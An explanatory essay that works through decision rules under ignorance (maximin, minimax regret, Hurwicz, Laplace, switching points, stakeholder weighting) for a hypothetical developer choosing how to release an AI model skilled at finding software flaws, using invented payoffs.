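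Mengesha suggests a registry to help developers and governments prepare for crises without having to agree on how likely they are. A public authority would describe a set of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find conflicting plans, or dangers that nobody has planned for, before a crisis begins. But companies have a reason to resist, because committing to a trigger leaves a developer less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

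## An AI release decision worked through

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and nobody at the company can defend a probability that it would help attackers. The developer is considering four acts: publishing the weights, giving everyone access through its own servers, giving access only to trusted testers, or withholding the model. Every number in this example is invented.

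| Act | E1: no serious help to attackers | E2: serious help, defences hold | E3: serious help, defences fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| General access | 80 | 65 | 10 |
| Trusted testers only | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Withhold | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Because the developer's choice must not affect which event is true, "defences fail" means that today's defences would fail against an attacker with full use of the model, whether or not any attacker ever gets such use. The acts differ in how many attackers could get the model and how much of its ability they could use.

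The utilities should cover only what the developer can still change. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of its proposals, tells officials to leave out sunk costs. The money already spent on training is a sunk cost, so it is no reason to release the model.

No act dominates another. Publishing is best in E1, general access in E2 and withholding in E3. Trusted testers is never best, but it beats withholding in E1 and E2, and publishing and general access in E3.

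### Five rules and four answers

The next table applies the five rules for decisions under ignorance. In the last row, lower is better.

| Rule | Publish | General access | Trusted testers | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 10 | 40 | 45 | Withhold |
| Maximax (best outcome) | 100 | 80 | 55 | 45 | Publish |
| Hurwicz, pessimism index 0.6 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 45 | Trusted testers |
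| Laplace (average) | 43.3 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 45 | General access |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 45 | 35 | 50 | 55 | General access |

Each of the four acts wins under at least one rule, so a committee that has only this table can find a respectable rule to support any of them.

Maximin selects withholding by a margin of 5, but this assumes that withholding is equally good in every event. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A model used internally can still cause harm or be stolen. If these risks lowered the value of withholding in E3 below 40, maximin would select trusted testers.

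Hurwicz's rule selects publishing if the pessimism index is below about 0.53, trusted testers from there to about 0.67, and withholding above that. It never selects general access, because it counts only the best and worst outcomes, which leaves out the 65 in E2. Denœux describes a rule from Ronald Yager that also counts the outcomes in between. The user chooses a degree of optimism, and the rule spreads the weight over the best, middle and worst outcomes as evenly as that degree allows. With an optimism of 0.7, the weights are about 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15, so general access is worth 64.8 and publishing 64.2. Hurwicz's rule with the same optimism gives publishing 70 and general access 59.

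### Changing the lists of acts and events

Suppose the board announces that it would never publish the weights. Nobody has learned anything about attackers, but removing that act lowers the best available utility in E1 from 100 to 80. The largest regret is now 30 for trusted testers and 35 for both general access and withholding, so minimax regret selects trusted testers instead of general access. An executive who wants general access could therefore get it by keeping publication on the list, even though the company would never publish.

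Laplace's rule has the same problem with events. Someone might split E3 according to whether attackers get in through unpatched software or through stolen passwords, with the same utilities in both cases. The average utilities over the four events are then 41.25 for general access, 45 for withholding and 46.25 for trusted testers. Laplace's rule now also selects trusted testers, because half of the listed events are disasters instead of a third.

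Either change could be honest. The board may have ruled out publishing, and the security team may need to plan for the two kinds of attack separately. But the developer should settle both lists before anyone calculates a result.

### Adding a ranking of the events

Now suppose the developer can defend the judgement that E1 is at least as likely as E2, and E2 at least as likely as E3. It can then compare the running averages, taking the events in that order.

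| Act | E1 | Average of E1 and E2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 100 | 65 | 43.3 |
| General access | 80 | 72.5 | 51.7 |
| Trusted testers only | 50 | 52.5 | 48.3 |
| Withhold | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Every average for general access is higher than the corresponding average for trusted testers or withholding, so general access has a higher expected utility than either under every probability assignment that fits the ranking. We can therefore rule out the two most cautious acts using a single judgement, without putting numbers on likelihood.

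The choice between publishing and general access is still open. Under every assignment that fits, publishing is better if the probability of E1 is above about 64%, and general access is better if it is below about 53%. Between those figures, the better option depends on how the remaining probability is divided between E2 and E3.

The lifting rule, which uses only the order of the outcomes, leads to much more reckless choices. Publishing the weights does better than each of the other acts in E1 and worse in E2 and E3, so the rule ranks publishing first whenever E1 is more likely than E2 and E3 together, however bad E3 is. Suppose E1, E2 and E3 have probabilities of 51%, 25% and 24%. With the utilities in the table, publishing has an expected utility of 58.5, just below the 59.5 for general access, so the mistake is small. If publishing were worth −1,000 in E3 instead of 0, its expected utility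 would be about −182, compared with 45 for withholding, and the rule would still rank it first.

### Replacing estimates with switching points

A committee that cannot agree on the probability of E3 may still agree that it is below some level. HM Treasury defines a switching value as the value a variable would have to reach for an option to stop being worthwhile, and asks officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option.

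HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a proposal with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £0.958 million. The investment could rise to £3.54 million − £0.958 million = £2.582 million before costs exceeded benefits. Officials who disagree about the exact investment then only have to ask whether it could overrun by 29%.

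The same method works for a probability. Compared with withholding, general access gains 35 in E1, gains 20 in E2 and loses 35 in E3. Let q be the probability of E3. If all the remaining probability belongs to E2, which is the less favourable case for general access, the two acts are equally good when

20(1 − q) = 35q, so q = 20/55, or about 36%.

If E1 has all the remaining probability, general access and withholding are equally good when 35(1 − q) = 35q, so q = 50%. General access is therefore better if the probability of E3 is below 36%, however E1 and E2 divide the rest, and withholding is better if it is above 50%. Between 36% and 50%, the better option depends on how E1 and E2 divide the rest. At 40%, for example, general access is better only if E1 has a probability above about 13%.

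These figures compare only two acts. General access is sure to beat release to trusted testers only if E3 is below 25%, and release to trusted testers beats withholding whenever E3 is below 50%. A developer should calculate the thresholds for each pair of acts it is seriously considering.

Experts can give ranges instead of single figures. Manski shows how to combine several ranges for the same quantity by keeping only the values that fall in all of them. Suppose three teams put the probability of E3 at 10% to 50%, 0% to 30%, and 5% to 60%. If all three ranges are right, the probability lies between 10% and 30%, which is narrower than any team's range and entirely below 36%. The method gives false precision if one team's range is too narrow. If the ranges do not overlap, at least one team is wrong, and the developer should find out which before going on.

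The utilities need the same scrutiny. HM Treasury warns that officials tend to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs, and requires a correction based on the size of past forecasting errors. Suppose the developer's earlier forecasts were too optimistic, so it lowers the utility of general access from 80 to 70 in E1 and from 65 to 55 in E2. The two switching points then fall from 36% and 50% to about 22% and 42%.

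### When the worst outcome is much worse

The utilities in the table make E3 look surprisingly mild. If publishing is worth 100 in E1 and 0 in E3, a utility of 45 for withholding means that the developer is indifferent between withholding the model and a lottery with a 45% chance of the best result and a 55% chance of the worst. Few people who regarded E3 as a disaster would accept that lottery.

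Suppose instead that E3 is worth −1,000 after publishing and −500 under general access, with the other utilities unchanged. The developer would now be indifferent between withholding and a wheel with a 5% chance of the worst result, which is still a bold attitude to risking disaster. In E3, general access is now worth 545 less than withholding, so the switching points become 20/565 and 35/580, or about 3.5% and 6%.

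The question for the experts is now much harder. They might be confident that the probability of E3 is below 36%, but unable to distinguish 2% from 8%. The ranking of events is also less useful, because it eliminates only withholding, which trusted testers still beats on all three running averages. The third average for general access is now about −118, far below the 48.3 for trusted testers. Minimax regret selects trusted testers, whose largest regret is 50, compared with 55 for withholding, 545 for general access and 1,045 for publishing.

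The stakes should also determine how strict the developer's tests are. Suppose it will give general access if the defences pass a test and withhold the model if they fail. Wrongly withholding in E1 loses 35 compared with general access. Wrongly releasing in E3 also loses 35 compared with withholding under the original utilities, but it loses 545 under the new ones. Manski evaluates a test by its expected regret, which is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes. If each mistake has a 10% chance, the expected regrets under the new utilities are 54.5 for wrongly releasing and 3.5 for wrongly withholding, so the developer should make the test much harder to pass and accept that it will wrongly withhold the model more often. Manski criticises the usual practice in medical trials, which is to fix the chance of one mistake at 5% and allow 10% to 20% for the other, regardless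 of how much harm each would do.

### Looking for a better act

The developer can also try to improve the list of acts. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in safety-critical industries often have to show, before they release a product, that they cannot reasonably reduce a risk further. Here the developer could reduce the risk with a staged release, which starts with trusted testers and widens access only if the defences hold. Suppose that, with the original utilities, a staged release is worth 70 in E1, 60 in E2 and 40 in E3.

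The staged release dominates trusted testers, since it is better in E1 and E2 and equally good in E3. Its regrets are 30, 5 and 5. Adding it doesn't change the other acts' regrets, because it is not the best act in any of the three events. Minimax regret now selects it, since its maximum regret is 30 and that of general access is 35. Laplace's rule and Hurwicz's rule with a pessimism index of 0.6 also select it. Maximin still selects withholding, whose worst payoff is 45, compared with 40 for the staged release.

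A developer that can defend the ranking of events gets a different answer if it combines the ranking with regret. It can calculate each act's largest expected regret over all the probability assignments that fit the ranking, again from running averages. This largest regret is 20 for general access, about 27 for publishing and 30 for the staged release, so general access is best. With the heavier losses in E3, the figure for general access rises to about 188, and the staged release is best even with the ranking. Withholding should stay in the regret calculation even though the ranking has eliminated it, because the developer could still withhold the model and withholding is the benchmark in E3.

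The staged release is worth 40 in E3 only if the developer always notices in the first stage that the defences would fail, and then stops. If it notices too late, the staged release turns into general access. Let c be the chance that it notices in time. With the original utilities, the staged release is worth 40c + 10(1 − c) in E3, and it is the minimax regret choice for any c above zero. With −500 for general access in E3, it is worth 40c − 500(1 − c), and its regret there is 545 − 540c. That is below the regret of 50 for trusted testers only if c is above about 92%.

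This is another switching point, and the security team can test it by running mock attacks and counting how many it notices in time. HM Treasury recommends a related method, real options analysis, for projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that it usually needs a probability for each scenario and can introduce spurious accuracy. Asking whether the team would catch 92% of failures partly avoids that problem.

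### Whose utilities count

So far the table has had one number for each combination of act and event, as if a release affected everyone equally. Suppose the rows for general access and withholding are averages over two groups. Users, including the developer, gain from the model. Bystanders, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers might target, do not use it.

| Group and act | E1 | E2 | E3 |
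|---|---|---|---|
| Users, general access | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Users, withhold | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bystanders, general access | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Bystanders, withhold | 60 | 60 | 60 |

For users, general access is better than withholding unless the probability of E3 is at least 86%. For bystanders, withholding dominates general access, so every rule that respects dominance ranks withholding higher. No evidence about attackers would resolve this disagreement. The original table counts the two groups equally, which hides the disagreement. If bystanders counted twice as much as users, the switching points between general access and withholding would fall from 36% and 50% to about 13% and 35%.

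HM Treasury asks officials to assess how the benefits, costs and risks of a proposal fall on different groups. When they weight the results by income, the weight for a group is

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3.

A pound lost by a group with half the median income then counts as about £2.46. Officials must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. A developer could adopt this requirement even if it rejects the formula, which concerns income and gives no way to compare a user's convenience with a patient's safety.

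Manski has society decide what counts as welfare and researchers decide which states are possible. Within a company, the same managers often do both, and their own revenue depends on what they decide. Under AI risk management standards, developers should consider affected communities and society at large. But Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving those people are still limited or little used, and that it can be unclear whom a frontier model will affect.

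Another approach lets each stakeholder set a minimum standard instead of adding utilities together. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder finds them acceptable. Stakeholders only accept or reject proposals, so they never have to state their utilities or compare them with anyone else's. A proposal may be a mixture, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. In one of the paper's examples, each of three options is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% is acceptable to all three.

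Suppose that people who defend software want at least 60 in E1, and hospitals want at least 40 in E3, measured by the original release table. Publishing and general access meet only the first demand, and trusted testers and withholding meet only the second. No mixture of the four acts meets both. A mixture that keeps 40 in E3 can offer at most about 51 in E1, by publishing with a chance of 1 in 9 and withholding otherwise. The staged release meets both demands, with 70 in E1 and 40 in E3. Choo and colleagues conclude that, in general, if no mixture is acceptable to everyone, the developer should change the options instead of searching longer for a compromise.

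Minimum standards have drawbacks too. One party can block a release by setting an impossible standard, so somebody has to decide who gets a veto. The model of Choo and colleagues judges a mixture by its average, but a hospital might reasonably refuse any lottery that includes publishing the weights, whatever its average. I think developers should use both methods, with separate tables for the main groups and a short list of outcomes that no group has to accept.

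### The order of work and the record

A developer can reduce the room for manipulation by doing the work in this order:

1. List the acts that are really available, including a staged one if possible.
2. Define the events so that the choice does not affect which is true, and so that someone could later judge which was.
3. Decide whose utilities count, and choose a rule with a written reason, before filling in the table.
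4. Fill in the utilities. Check them with a wheel, as in the question about a 55% chance of the worst result.
5. Remove any dominated acts, then use whatever comparisons of likelihood the evidence supports.
6. Calculate the switching points and ask the experts which side of each one the evidence favours. If they can answer, that may settle the choice.
7. If it does not, apply the rule. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable utilities, acts and events, and report any change in the result.

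The developer should then write down what it decided and why. This is a possible record for the staged release, which assumes the original utilities and no defensible ranking of events.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Events | E1, E2 and E3 as defined above, and the name of the person who will judge which was true |
| Utilities | The release table, the separate figures for users and bystanders, and the results with heavier losses in E3 |
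| Rule and reason | Minimax regret, because the developer considers itself answerable both for harm it allows and for benefits it withholds |
| Switching points | The staged release beats withholding if E3 is below 75%. General access beats the staged release if E3 is below 14%. Publishing beats it if E1 is above 57%. |
| What would reopen the decision | An attack that gets past the defences in the first stage, a rival's release of a similar model, good evidence for the ranking of events, or a new option |

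The record includes publishing, even though the developer rejected it, because a critic who is confident that the probability of E1 is above 57% has an argument that the developer should answer. With the heavier losses, the critic would also need the probability of E3 to be below 3%, which is much harder to defend.

In Europe, part of this record would serve a legal purpose. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before deploying it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A regulator who also received the utilities and switching points could see which figure would have to be wrong for the decision to change.

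### Signs that someone chose the rule to fit the conclusion

Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy." People can do the same with a table like this one by choosing the rule that gives the result they want. The clearest sign would be that the committee adopted minimax regret only after seeing that maximin would withhold the model, in which case its stated reason would deserve little trust. A developer that used maximin for its last model and minimax regret for this one should be able to name a relevant difference between the two decisions.

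The lists may also show signs of bad faith, such as an act that the company would never take or one event split much more finely than the others. A critic can restore the earlier list and see whether the choice changes. A change doesn't prove bad faith, since adding the staged release also changed the choice and was an improvement. The test is whether the developer would have made the same edit if it had moved the result the other way.

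Utilities are suspect when they fall just on the side of a switching point that favors the act management prefers, or when the people who gain from a release supplied all of them. A precise probability is also suspect if it appears after months in which everyone agreed that nobody could give one. A colleague who does not know management's preference can choose a rule before seeing the results, then repeat the calculation from a table with the names of the acts removed.

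Finally, Manski points out that when no act dominates the others and the true state is unknown, the most anyone can claim is that a choice is reasonable by a stated rule. A developer whose memo claims the chosen act is optimal has probably left some of the possible events, or some of the people affected, out of its table.
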